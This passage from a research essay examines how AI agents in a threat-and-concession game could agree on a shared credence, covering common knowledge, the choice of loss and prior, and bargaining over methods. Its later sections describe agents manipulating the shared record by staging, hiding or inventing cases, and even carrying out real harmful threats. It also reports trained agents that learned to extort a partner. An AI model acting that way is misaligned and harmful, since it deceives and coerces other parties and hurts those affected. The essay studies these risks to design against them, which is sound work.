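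The same reasoning applies to a second general who has confirmed the message but heard nothing back, and then to every later step. The generals never attack, however many messages get through. More reliable messengers don't help, because a general waiting for a reply always thinks the last message they sent is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply.

The problem disappears if the generals reliably follow orders. Suppose the first is ordered to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second to attack after receiving at least one message. They attack together with probability $0.8\times0.99=0.792$, and the first attacks alone with probability 0.008. Before learning anything, the first general has an expected payoff of $0.792-0.08\approx0.71$, compared with 0.8 if messages never got lost. Morris and Shin conclude that coordination is much easier for agents that follow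 given rules than for agents that decide at each step what serves them best.

This is a reason to build the procedure into the agents. Principals can also choose the rule so that a lost message does little harm. Conflict requires Threatener's credence to be higher than Target's, so Target should switch first when new data raise the credence, and Threatener should switch first when new data lower it. In the example, Target would adopt 0.22 as soon as it sent the file, and Threatener would adopt it on receipt. If the file got lost, Threatener would stay at 0.15 and make no threat. A lost confirmation wouldn't matter. Avoiding conflict this way depends on Target's willingness to concede at 0.22, which is a question of compliance.

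It also helps if a third party sends the data to both agents. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* studies a variant of Rubinstein's game in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. If messages rarely fail, the players can coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding action. With the generals' payoffs, a general who receives the mediator's message assigns probability 0.99 to the other having received it, whereas before this probability could be just under one half. Attacking then brings $0.99-0.10=0.89$ on average. For the shared record, this favors having an independent register send every update to both agents over having one agent forward updates to the other.

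Posting the record in public may work even better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, a public event can make a conclusion common knowledge if everyone knows that the others can draw the same conclusion from it. This can fail if someone misses the event, or suspects that someone else missed or misunderstood it. Requiring both agents to consult a register with a cut-off date well before the encounter removes most of these doubts.

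Lederman argues that people never achieve common knowledge, even from public information. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice and Bob both see a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Alice can't rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, Bob couldn't rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to Alice, and so on down to 100 cm. So they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Two agents that compare exact copies of a digital file avoid this problem of gradual differences in perception, but each may still doubt that the other's comparison worked.

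Morris and Shin report that if players with finitely many actions can coordinate under common knowledge, they can nearly do so under *common $p$-belief*, as long as $p$ is close enough to 1. Something is common $p$-belief among agents if all of them give it probability at least $p$, all give probability at least $p$ to everyone's doing so, and so on. Some conflict is still possible in the threat game, because a commitment type that is 95% sure that Target has the latest record will accept a 5% risk of carrying out its threat.

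Whether the agents have met this condition can depend on its exact definition. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) compares common $p$-belief with a chain in which each agent believes the claim, believes that the other believes it, and so on, with each link assessed separately. The two are equivalent under certainty but not when beliefs are probabilistic, because an agent that gives 0.95 to each of two claims may give only 0.90 to both being true. Morris constructs cases in which the chain almost always holds at a level close to 1, while common belief never holds even at a level slightly above one half. So a log showing that each agent was confident about every link separately doesn't establish that they had approximate common knowledge of the record.

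### Compared with coordinating on the whole agent

Clifton presents the shared loss as a weaker alternative to full coordination. In the 2020 post, an agent is a learning algorithm, a function from everything the agent has observed to its next action. This function includes how the agent forms its credences. Principals who chose both algorithms together could therefore make their agents compute the same credence from the shared record in every situation and coordinate their actions.

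Clifton says this much coordination might be unrealistic, and work on training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners supports this view. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* that the usual methods assume every agent knows the task exactly and that this is common knowledge. Developers who train agents in simulation would need identical simulators, so they would have to share code or agree on every implementation detail. The paper argues that this is hard when several parties don't know each other.

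Anwar and colleagues instead train agents on imperfect copies of the task, so that each learns to expect its partner to have seen a different version. This requires less agreement, but the agents must still have common knowledge of the range of possible tasks and of how the copies may differ. The shared-loss procedure requires the principals to share one data file and a short formula, which two rival developers could plausibly do without revealing how they train their agents.

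Because the agents agree on less, more can still go wrong. A shared credence helps only if they also agree on the threshold. If Threatener thinks that Target would lose 200 instead of 100 from a carried-out threat, it will put the threshold at 0.1. At a shared credence of 0.15, it will then expect Target to concede, but Target will refuse. The principals therefore have to fix the threshold as well. The agents must also recognise when they are in an encounter that the agreement covers. Clifton leaves this open, but suggests that Threatener might itself prefer to settle on a common credence if it sees a high enough risk of conflict.

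A later proposal, *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021), tries to cover these wider differences by having agents exchange models of their whole situation, including the payoffs, and combine them into one. In a simulated example, two agents estimate the payoffs of a game with independent errors. If each acts on its own estimate, they clash a quarter of the time. If they average their reported estimates, each has a reason to distort its report, so each refuses to go ahead when the other's report is too far from its own.

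These refusals discourage lying, but they sometimes keep the agents from agreeing on a model. The shared-loss procedure avoids this problem because it uses no reports. For the same reason, it can't use anything that only one agent knows.

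## Choosing the loss, the models and the starting weights

The shared-loss procedure doesn't use the agents' reports of their beliefs, so neither agent can gain by misreporting. But the principals still have to agree on the loss, the model class and the starting weights, and these choices can determine whether the computed credence falls above or below 0.2. A principal who expects to send out a Threatener will argue for choices that tend to give high credences, and Target's principal will argue for choices that tend to give low ones.

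### When two proper losses disagree

In the example with 40 refused threats, 6 of them from commitment types, the logarithmic and quadratic losses agreed on 0.15 because the model class contained every credence from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that the principals allow only two candidates, 0.05 and 0.30, perhaps because each comes from a different theory of how developers build such agents. The average losses on the same record are:

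| Candidate credence | Logarithmic loss | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.493 | 0.138 |
| 0.30 | 0.484 | 0.150 |

The agents adopt 0.30 with the logarithmic loss, and Target concedes, whereas with the quadratic loss they adopt 0.05 and a commitment type makes no threat. Both losses are proper, but proper losses can rank two wrong answers differently. The choice of loss can therefore matter when the model class is *misspecified*, meaning that it contains no correct model.

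The losses can rank the candidates differently because they penalize surprises differently. At a credence of 0.05, each commitment type in the record adds 3.0 to the logarithmic loss, compared with 1.2 at a credence of 0.30. The quadratic loss can't exceed 1 for any single case, so it penalizes a credence of 0.05 less for the same surprises. With these two candidates, the losses favor different ones when the observed frequency is between about 0.146 and 0.175.

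Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, explain such disagreements in terms of decisions. They use an older result that every proper loss for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of the losses of decision makers with different thresholds. A decision maker with threshold $c$ loses $c$ by acting when the event doesn't happen and $1-c$ by failing to act when it does. If losses are measured in hundreds, Target has $c=0.2$, because conceding to a bluffer wastes 20 and refusing a commitment type loses 80 more than conceding would have.

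The quadratic loss gives every threshold the same weight. The logarithmic loss gives threshold $c$ a weight of

$$\frac{1}{c(1-c)},$$

which is about 21 at a threshold of 0.05 but only 4.8 at 0.30. The choice between the two candidates affects only decision makers with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.30. If the true frequency is 0.15, those with thresholds below 0.15 do better when everyone adopts 0.30, and those with thresholds above 0.15 do better when everyone adopts 0.05. The logarithmic loss gives more weight to the people with low thresholds, and this is enough to change the winner. As Elliott and colleagues put it, a forecaster who picks a loss is implicitly favoring some decision makers over others.

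A loss that puts all the weight on Target's actual threshold of 0.2 would select 0.05, since Target does better by refusing when the frequency is 0.15. But Threatener's principal has no reason to accept this loss, because it measures errors only by how much they hurt Target.

The effect also occurs outside contrived pairs of candidates. In one simulation by Elliott and colleagues, the log-odds of an event rose with the square root of a predictor, but in the model they rose in proportion to the predictor itself. For some thresholds, fitting this model with quadratic instead of logarithmic loss changed about 17.5% of decisions. In another simulation the model was also wrong, but its errors were symmetric and the choice of loss made no difference.

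Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, sets out when the choice can't matter. All proper losses rank two forecasts the same way, given enough data, if three conditions hold:

- both forecasts come from correctly specified models;
- neither model contains estimation error;
- one forecaster has all the information that the other has.

If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. The second condition is hard to meet with short records, even if the principals have found the right kind of model. In one simulation, Patton compared a simple but wrong model with a correct one whose parameters had to be estimated from 100 observations. The simple model had the lower squared error, but the correct model did better under some other losses that are also minimized, on average, by forecasting the true mean.

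The third condition fails when candidate models come from different sources. Patton imagines one forecaster who sees a weak signal that changes often and another who sees a warning of rare crises. Which of them forecasts better depends on whether the loss penalizes large errors more heavily in one direction. In real data, the US Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts beat those of a panel of professional forecasters by squared error, and the panel's forecasts beat those from a survey of consumers, but this order changed under losses that penalized errors in one direction more.

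Patton advises anyone who commissions forecasts to name one specific loss in advance. Principals should do this too, because if they agree only that the loss must be proper, each side can still argue for the proper loss that favors it. But this advice leaves open which loss to name.

### A wider model class

If the model class includes every credence from 0 to 1, the dispute over losses disappears in this example. The principals should therefore prefer a wide class when the question is a single frequency.

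This is harder when the probability depends on the circumstances. Commitment types may be more common among agents from certain developers, or among those that make small demands. There are many ways to combine such features, and 40 encounters can't distinguish between most of them, so a class of models large enough to contain the truth will have many members that fit the record about equally well. A class small enough to fit will probably leave out the truth.

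Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2021), in *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, cite a finding that models of the death penalty's effect on homicide, differing only in plausible assumptions, give estimates ranging from 20 lives saved per execution to 60 lives lost. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore choose a plausible model that gave it.

### Starting weights and short records

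The starting weights matter most when the record is short. Suppose it contains only 7 refused threats, one of them from a commitment type. With equal weights on every credence, the best fit is $1/7\approx0.143$. But picking the best fit works badly on short records, because if none of the 7 threats had come from a commitment type, the agents would adopt a credence of 0 and treat commitment types as impossible.

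A common alternative is to average the candidates instead of picking one. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's starting weight by the probability it gave to the record, and the agents adopt the weighted average. If the starting weights are proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, then after $k$ commitment types in $n$ encounters the average is

$$\frac{k+a}{n+a+b}.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ act like imaginary earlier encounters, $a$ with commitment types and $b$ with bluffers. A *uniform* prior, which gives every value of $p$ the same weight, has $a=b=1$, so the adopted credence is $2/9\approx0.222$ and Target concedes. The *Jeffreys* prior, another standard choice, has $a=b=1/2$, so the adopted credence is $1.5/8\approx0.188$ and Target refuses. The difference between the two priors, half an imaginary encounter of each kind, therefore determines who gets the 20.

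The principals could look for a neutral prior, one that doesn't build in an opinion about the answer. Statisticians have proposed several, and each depends on some other choice.

#### Uniform priors

A uniform prior depends on how one expresses the quantity. Equal weight on every value of $p$ is not the same as equal weight on every value of $p^2$, the chance that two unrelated Threateners are both committed. It also differs from equal weight on every value of the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For one commitment type in 7 encounters, the results are:

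| Starting weights | Adopted credence | Target's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every log-odds | 0.143 | Refuses |
| Jeffreys | 0.188 | Refuses |
| Equal for every $p$ | 0.222 | Concedes |
| Equal for every $p^2$ | 0.300 | Concedes |

Three of these four priors are uniform over something. A uniform prior on $p$ is also not neutral between the agents, because it puts 80% of its weight on values above Target's threshold before any data are seen.

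#### The Jeffreys prior

The Jeffreys prior solves this problem. Its weights are proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how well an observation distinguishes nearby values of $p$. Anyone who follows this rule gets the same answer whether they work with $p$, $p^2$ or the log-odds.

But Fisher information depends on how the data were collected. Suppose a register lists 10 refused threats, and the second commitment type appeared in the tenth case. If the register was set to stop at 10 cases, the Jeffreys prior has $a=b=1/2$ and gives a credence of $2.5/11\approx0.227$. If it was set to stop at the second commitment type, the Jeffreys prior has $a=0$ and $b=1/2$, and the credence is $2/10.5\approx0.190$. The cases are the same under both stopping rules, but Target concedes under one and refuses under the other. Principals who want to use the Jeffreys prior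 therefore also have to fix the rule for collecting data.

#### Maximum entropy

The *maximum entropy* method picks the most spread-out distribution that satisfies whatever constraints the principals agree on. If they agree on nothing, it gives every possibility the same probability, so the result depends on how they list the possibilities. With the types "committed" and "bluffing", each gets probability 0.5. If they instead list "committed" and four kinds of bluffer, the probability of commitment falls to 0.2, which is low enough that Target refuses. Each principal therefore has a reason to argue for a longer list, Target's by dividing the bluffers into more types and Threatener's by dividing the committed.

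Adding constraints reduces this problem, but the principals then argue about the constraints instead. If they could agree, for example, that the probability of commitment is 0.15, they wouldn't need the method.

#### Simplicity

A simplicity-based prior gives a model with a description of $\ell$ bits a weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The length depends on the description language. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, so a long enough record will outweigh the difference.

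A short record may not outweigh the starting weights. The 40 encounters in the earlier example are only 1.44 times as probable under a credence of 0.30 as under 0.05. If the agreed language takes one more bit to describe the 0.30 model than the 0.05 model, the agents will adopt 0.05.

Of these four, the Jeffreys prior seems the easiest to defend for a single frequency, because it removes one arbitrary choice and the principals can fix the collection rule in advance. But when the evidence is close to the threshold, any prior favors one side. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo go further and argue that spread-out priors and penalties for complexity aren't desirable in themselves when a group makes a decision, and that they matter only if the people deciding believe in them or agree to them through bargaining.

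### When more data make the choice harmless

With 40 encounters, the uniform and Jeffreys priors always lead to the same decision. Target refuses if the record contains 7 or fewer commitment types and concedes if it contains 8 or more.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. QuantEcon's lecture on the theorem, *Merging of Opinions*, considers two agents who start from different priors and see the same endless stream of data. If each gives some probability to everything the other considers possible, both should be certain that their forecasts of all future data will eventually agree.

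In the lecture's example, a sceptic expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%. After 600 flips, 64% of them heads, their probabilities for the next flip differ by only about 0.01. Their forecasts of longer sequences take longer to agree. At that point, the two agents still give probabilities 0.23 apart to some event about the future flips.

An agent that is certain of 0.05 and another that is certain of 0.30 will never converge, because each attributes any departure from its own figure to chance. Principals should therefore give nonzero starting weight to every value that the other side takes seriously.

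The theorem also doesn't specify how much data the agents need. Suppose Target's principal favors the sceptic's prior ($a=1$, $b=8$) and Threatener's principal favors the optimist's ($a=8$, $b=1$). If 15% of refused threats come from commitment types, the sceptic's prior always gives a credence below the threshold of 0.2, but the optimist's does so only after about 124 encounters. If the frequency is 19%, the optimist's takes about 620. Both credences converge on that frequency at the same rate, but when it is nearer the threshold, the optimist's credence has to get closer to it before falling below 0.2.

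Before principals see the record, they can work out, for a given record size, which counts would lead to different decisions under the priors they are considering. If those counts are few or unlikely, the choice of prior isn't worth a long argument.

### Data that cannot decide

More data help only if the candidate models make different predictions about the data. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* gives an example where they don't, using the ultimatum game. A Proposer offers a Responder a share $s$ of a pot. If the Responder accepts, they divide the pot that way, and otherwise both get nothing.

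In experiments, people often reject small offers. They may dislike unfairness, or they may want a reputation for rejecting unfair offers in case they play again. In Clifton's model, the Responder considers any offer below 0.4 unfair. Accepting an unfair offer has a psychological cost of $F$, and rejecting it brings an expected future benefit of $I$. The Responder therefore accepts an unfair offer if

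$$s-F>I,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s>F+I.$$

Only the sum $F+I$ affects what the Responder does. Consider two models of the Responder:

| | $F$ | $I$ | Lowest offer accepted in the record | Lowest offer accepted in a one-off game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness model | 0.15 | 0.05 | just above 0.20 | just above 0.15 |
| Reputation model | 0.05 | 0.15 | just above 0.20 | just above 0.05 |

Both models predict that the Responder will reject offers below 0.20 and accept those above it, so they fit any record equally well. A starting weight of 0.9 on the reputation model therefore stays at 0.9, however many rounds are played.

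Now the Proposer makes an offer in a game that both players know they won't repeat. The Responder has no reputation to protect, so $I$ drops out and only $F$ matters. An offer just above 0.15 is acceptable under both models and leaves the Proposer with about 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 leaves the Proposer with about 0.95, but only if the reputation model is correct. The lower offer has the higher expected payoff if the weight on the reputation model is more than $0.85/0.95\approx0.895$.

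A Proposer with a weight of 0.9 therefore makes the low offer. If the fairness model is correct, the Responder rejects it and both get nothing. A Proposer with a weight of 0.5 would have offered 0.15 and reached a deal. The record affected this choice only by showing that $F+I=0.2$.

A similar problem arises in the threat game if we drop the earlier assumption that only commitment types carry out refused threats. Some bluffers might also carry them out when others are watching, to build a reputation. Suppose Threateners carried out 30% of the refused threats in the record. If all of those Threateners were commitment types, the credence for a final, unobserved encounter should be 0.30. If half were protecting their reputations, it should be 0.15. With a starting weight of $w$ on the explanation that all were commitment types, the average credence is $0.15+0.15w$. Target concedes if this is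 above 0.20, which requires $w$ to be above 1/3. A longer record of watched encounters would not change $w$.

Clifton gives two reasons to expect this problem to be worse when the data come from other agents. There are more models to consider, since a model of one agent may have to include that agent's model of others. Agents may also deliberately hide their private information, as when a bluffer imitates a commitment type. The best remedy is to find data on which the models differ, such as unobserved encounters that someone later reveals. Otherwise the principals have to agree on $w$.

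#### Agreeing on frequencies but not on what they mean

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even a little doubt about how to interpret data can keep agents disagreeing forever. In an adapted version of their binary example, two principals want to know whether a developer builds its agents to carry out threats. One gives this a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3. Inspectors run a very long series of tests, each of which either flags a commitment or doesn't, and both principals see every result.

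The first principal is almost sure that the tests flag close to 70% of the time if the developer builds such agents and close to 30% if it doesn't. The second is almost sure of figures close to 75% and 25%. Each also leaves a tiny chance that the tests are uninformative, in which case every rate of flags is equally likely whether or not the developer builds such agents.

| Observed rate of flags | First principal's credence | Second principal's credence |
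|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 1 | 2/3 |
| 72.5% | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 75% | 1/3 | about 1 |

If the rate is 70%, the first principal becomes nearly certain of the commitment. The second sees that 70% doesn't fit either figure they expected, concludes that the tests are uninformative and keeps the original credence. At 75% the positions reverse. Whatever the rate is, their credences stay at least 1/3 apart. Before the tests, each principal is almost certain that they will learn the truth and the other won't.

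This is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because both principals come to agree on how often future tests will flag. They disagree about what the flags mean, which is what they need to know.

It can be reasonable to respond to strong evidence by dismissing the test. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to searching a country for a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a program, but residue at every site would suggest that something was wrong with the measurements.

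Their main theorem is that for any model in which agents would eventually agree, some arbitrarily small amount of doubt about the signals leads to lasting disagreement, though not every kind of doubt does. In one standard family of examples, agreement survives if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off quickly, as with a normal distribution, but not if it falls off slowly. Agents may also come close to agreeing for a long time before finer details of the data lead them to disagree again.

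A shared formula prevents this kind of disagreement only if it specifies both how likely the claim was at the start and how to interpret the data. For the inspections, the principals would have to fix in advance the expected flag rates and the starting weight on the possibility that the tests are uninformative.

### Agreeing before roles are known

If the evidence can't settle these choices, the principals could make them before they know which choices will help them. Suppose that a principal's agent will be Threatener with probability $r$ and Target otherwise. A method that gives a credence above 0.2 brings Threatener 20 and costs Target 20, so its expected value to that principal, compared with a method that gives a lower one, is

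$$20r-20(1-r)=40r-20.$$

At $r=0.5$ this is zero, and the principal has no reason to favor a high or low credence. A powerful principal that expects to make most of the threats, with $r=0.7$, expects to gain 8 from a high credence, while the other principal, with $r=0.3$, expects to lose 8. Early agreement removes the conflict of interest only if the principals are uncertain about their roles, and large differences in power are often obvious long before an encounter.

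Keeping the demand unknown helps less. The threshold rises with the demand, so the difference between 0.188 and 0.222 matters only for demands between 18.8 and 22.2, and a principal that doesn't know the demand has less to gain from insisting on one prior. But a higher credence never hurts Threatener and never helps Target, so a principal that knows its role still knows whether to push for a higher or lower credence.

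Uncertainty about roles also doesn't make principals care about accuracy. Suppose transferring resources is wasteful, so that Threatener gains only 15 of the 20 that Target loses. A principal equally likely to have either role then expects to lose 2.5 from a high credence. Both principals would prefer a method that gives a low credence whatever the record shows. Agreeing on such a method might be good, since it would discourage threats, but the low credence would be a policy choice and not an estimate of how many Threateners are committed.

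### Testing the choices on held-out cases

The principals can also set aside part of the record, apply each proposed method to the rest, and adopt the method that best predicts the cases they set aside. This test rules out plainly bad methods, and neither side can easily object to it in advance.

Testing on held-out cases can't resolve the disputes that matter most here. The principals need a loss to compare predictions, and 0.30 may score better on those cases under the logarithmic loss while 0.05 scores better under the quadratic. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020) explains that correctly specified models with the same information perform equally well on new data under any proper loss, apart from chance, but that this can't be assumed when the model is misspecified. The test also can't separate Clifton's two models of the Responder, because they predict every held-out round equally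 well.

Small differences between priors are also hard to detect. Suppose the true frequency is 0.15 and the principals want to compare the credences of 0.222 and 0.188 that the two priors give after the 7-case record. The second has a lower expected logarithmic loss, but only by about 0.012 per case. The principals would need about 170 held-out cases for this difference to be twice its standard error. Updating on that many cases would make the choice between the two priors irrelevant.

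### Bargaining over the rule

If no test or principle settles the choice, the principals have to bargain. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo study experts who want the same outcome but have different priors. The experts use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which picks the option with the largest product of both sides' expected gains over the status quo. They can bargain before they see the data, over a rule for responding to every possible result, or afterwards, over what to do.

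Waiting can make everyone worse off. In one of the paper's examples, two experts can keep the status quo or adopt one of two new treatments. Each treatment helps in one state of the world and does greater harm in the other. Suppose the benefit is 1, the harm is 2, and the experts favor different treatments, each giving probability 0.8 to the state in which their preferred treatment works.

If the two experts bargain in advance, their positions are symmetric, and they agree to act as if both states were equally likely. They will adopt a treatment if the evidence favors its state by more than 2 to 1. If they wait, the sceptical expert has a veto. This expert started with odds of 4 to 1 against the treatment and will accept it only if the evidence favors it by more than 8 to 1. Evidence of 5 to 1 would therefore lead them to adopt the new treatment if they had bargained in advance, but not if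 they had waited. At the start, both would have preferred to bargain in advance.

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that, with two possible states and under some technical conditions, bargaining after the data arrive always leads to decisions that some other rule would improve on in both states. This is another reason to freeze the method early. Such commitments have some precedent, as government agencies and research journals increasingly require researchers to file an analysis plan before they collect data.

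Bargaining in advance also produces starting weights. The experts agree on the rule that a single planner would choose if the planner's prior were a weighted average of theirs. Each expert's weight is inversely proportional to what they expect to gain from the agreement, so the more pessimistic expert gets more weight. When the data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards whichever expert predicted them better.

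One principal is certain of 0.05 and the other is certain of 0.30. If their weights start equal, the data from the 40 encounters change them to 0.41 and 0.59. The average credence is then 0.198, and Target refuses. If the second principal had bargained for a starting weight of 0.55, the average would have been 0.210 and Target would have conceded, so the principals now have reason to bargain over the starting weights.

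Unlike the experts in this model, Target and Threatener want different things and don't know each other's beliefs. When one side's gain is the other's loss, bargaining over the weights is mostly bargaining over the 20, and it reveals little about who has the better evidence.

#### Compromise credences scored for accuracy

Philosophers have asked what compromise two agents should reach if they care only about accuracy. Moss (2011), in *Scoring Rules and Epistemic Compromise*, proposes that they average the value each expects from a credence, where value depends on accuracy, and choose the credence with the highest average. This is equivalent to minimizing the average of their expected losses.

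*Disagreement and Epistemic Utility-Based Compromise* (Staffel 2014) examines the case where both agents use the same proper loss. The compromise with the lowest average expected loss is then the plain average of their credences. This is because the average of the two agents' expected losses for any compromise equals its expected loss under the average credence, and a proper loss makes that lowest when the compromise is the average credence itself. For credences of 0.15 and 0.35, the compromise is 0.25.

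The compromise changes if the agents measure accuracy differently. If the agent at 0.15 uses the logarithmic loss and the agent at 0.35 uses the quadratic loss, the compromise is about 0.198. If they swap losses, it is about 0.29. The logarithmic loss rises faster as the credence moves away from the agent's own, so the compromise ends up closer to the credence of the agent who uses it. An agent could exploit this by claiming to use a steeper loss. The agents would also have to agree on how to compare the units of two different losses.

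The philosopher Robert Williams (2020) applies Nash's solution to the same problem in *Solving the epistemic bargaining problem*. He finds that two agents who are both sufficiently motivated to compromise will settle on the plain average only if they are equally motivated. For example, suppose that both use the quadratic loss and that each agent's gain is what it would lose without an agreement minus its squared distance from the compromise. If each would lose 0.04 without an agreement, the compromise between 0.15 and 0.35 is 0.25. If the agent at 0.15 would lose 0.10 instead, it needs the agreement more than the other agent does and concedes more, so the compromise is about 0.29.

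These proposals could help principals who have the same goal but different evidence. But between Target and Threatener, they have the same problem as averaging, because the compromise depends on credences that each agent can misreport. A formula that the principals freeze early and apply to the shared record avoids this, but it gives both sides a new reason to influence what goes into the record.

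## Protecting the shared record from manipulation

An agent that can't misreport its credence can still change the data. In the running example, the shared record contains 40 refused threats, 6 of them from commitment types, which gives a credence of 0.15. Suppose Threatener's principal stages three more refused threats between agents it secretly controls, and the threatening agent carries out all three. The record now contains 9 commitment types in 43 cases, a frequency of 0.209, so Target must concede.

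### When staging pays

Suppose a record contains $n$ cases, $k$ of them from commitment types, and Target's threshold is $t$. Adding $s$ carried-out threats pushes the frequency above the threshold when

$$\frac{k+s}{n+s}>t,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s>\frac{tn-k}{1-t}.$$

Here the last fraction is $(8-6)/0.8=2.5$, so Threatener needs three cases. If each case costs $c$ to stage and Threatener expects to win $m$ later concessions worth 20 each, staging them is worthwhile when $20m>3c$.

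| How Threatener adds the cases | Cost per case | Total cost | Concessions needed to profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small staged threats between its principal's own agents | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Real threats against other agents | 50 | 150 | 8 |

Real threats are more worrying because each one also causes its victim to lose 100. A Threatener that expects at least eight later concessions has a reason to carry out real threats just to change the record, so a procedure meant to prevent conflict could cause it.

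A longer record is harder to manipulate. With 60 commitment types in 400 cases, Threatener would need 26 staged cases. But more Targets may rely on a longer record, which would make changing it more valuable.

Target's principal can respond by staging bluffs. Two bluffs lower the frequency to $9/45=0.2$, which is low enough for Target to refuse. At this threshold it takes four staged bluffs to cancel one staged commitment, but bluffs are easy to stage because nobody has to carry anything out. If both sides keep staging events, the frequency will depend mostly on how much each is willing to spend.

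### Signalling, hiding and inventing cases

Carrying out threats to build a reputation is a form of *signalling*, which means making a sacrifice to influence what others believe. If carrying out threats is a much smaller sacrifice for commitment types than for bluffers, commitment types can do it so often that no bluffer would copy them. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, note that observers lose no information in such a case. Observers do lose information when agents also differ in how easily they can game the data, because a long list of carried-out threats may then come from a committed agent or from one that can easily stage threats.

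Bluffers can also make themselves hard to distinguish from commitment types, which is one source of the identifiability problem that Clifton describes. One way is to avoid being refused, since a Target's concession doesn't reveal whether the threat was a bluff. Suppose 11 of the 34 bluffers in the record had threatened only Targets that were sure to concede. The record would then show 6 commitment types in 29 cases, a proportion of 0.207, even though every entry was accurate.

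Hiding 11 refused bluffs would have the same effect. Target's side gains from hiding carried-out threats instead. After Threatener has staged its three cases, hiding one commitment lowers the frequency to $8/42\approx0.19$.

*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models the damage that hidden cases can do when a firm sells to a series of customers. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never erases anything, while an opportunistic firm can supply low quality and cheaply erase the evidence. Customers see the remaining entries but not how many were erased, so only the length of a good record suggests honesty. Pei proves that if firms last long enough, even a small chance that a firm is opportunistic can wipe out the gains from building a reputation, because customers expect honest firms to have long records and distrust every firm with a short one.

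Inventing encounters outright is cheaper still if nobody checks them.

AI agents may also learn to influence another agent's inferences without anyone planning it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to infer its partner's strategy from the partner's moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by choosing moves that led the first to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative. This is encouraging, but agents in the threat game may have to carry out harmful threats to influence each other's beliefs.

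### Credences that change what they predict

The shared credence can distort the record even if nobody stages anything. If every Target adopts 0.15 and refuses, commitment types stop making threats and only bluffers add new cases. Twenty more bluffs would lower the frequency to $6/60=0.10$. If every Target adopts 0.209 and concedes, the record stops growing because no more threats are refused, so new cases can't correct an error that pushed the credence above the threshold.

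In *performative prediction*, using a prediction changes the data that people later use to update it. A prediction is *performatively stable* if it best fits the data that results from using it. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example with no stable prediction. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. If the forecaster refits to the latest outcome each time, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

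Fitting the average of all past outcomes works better here, because the predictions settle near 0.5. Farina and Perdomo prove more generally that if a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then choosing at random among the models it has produced is approximately stable, however people respond to the predictions. For prior selection, both agents would have to use the same random draw, since separate draws could give them different credences.

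A stable credence can also be misleading. Suppose Threatener's side adds staged cases whenever the frequency is 0.2 or lower and stops when it is higher, while others keep adding honest cases. The frequency will then hover around 0.2, no matter how rare commitment types are.

When several pairs of agents use the same record, each pair's credence can also affect the others'. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, study when such systems settle. They use a matrix of bounds on how far a change in one agent's model can move another's best response. Repeated refitting converges if the matrix's *spectral radius*, the long-run factor by which the network amplifies changes, is below 1.

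For example, suppose four agents form a ring and each passes on 0.8 of any change to the next. A change returns at $0.8^4\approx0.41$ of its original size, so the system settles. An earlier test that combines all the influences into one number gives 1.6 here, so it can't guarantee convergence. If each agent passed on 1.1 times any change, a change would return 1.46 times as large. The convergence result assumes that small changes in a model have small effects, which isn't true when a credence crosses Target's threshold.

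#### Responding less to the data

Principals can make manipulation less rewarding by letting the record influence the credence less. Frankel and Kartik study a designer who estimates an agent's natural behavior from its observed behavior. The designer gives the observation a weight $\beta$, and agents game it more when $\beta$ is higher. Suppose that natural behavior has variance 1 and is unrelated to the ability to game. With one choice of the remaining numbers, the expected squared error is

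$$(1-\beta)^2+0.875\,\beta^4.$$

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences, and the second is the error from gaming. A designer who ignores gaming sets $\beta=1$ and gets an error of 0.875. A designer who keeps refitting to the gamed data may settle at 0.7, where the error is 0.30. Committing to a weight of 0.6 lowers the error to 0.27, because agents then game the data less.

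When using the shared record, the principals could start from a baseline credence of 0.10 and move only 60% of the way to the observed frequency. Threatener would then need seven staged cases instead of three. But an honest frequency of 0.25 would give a credence of only 0.19, so Target would refuse when it should concede. The principals would also have to agree on the baseline.

### Fitting data that interested parties supply

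Sometimes the agents must supply the data. The fashion company Zara used store managers' requests to forecast demand, but managers often asked for more than they needed when a popular item was scarce. In *Incentive compatible regression learning*, Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) ask when a method for fitting such data gives people no reason to lie.

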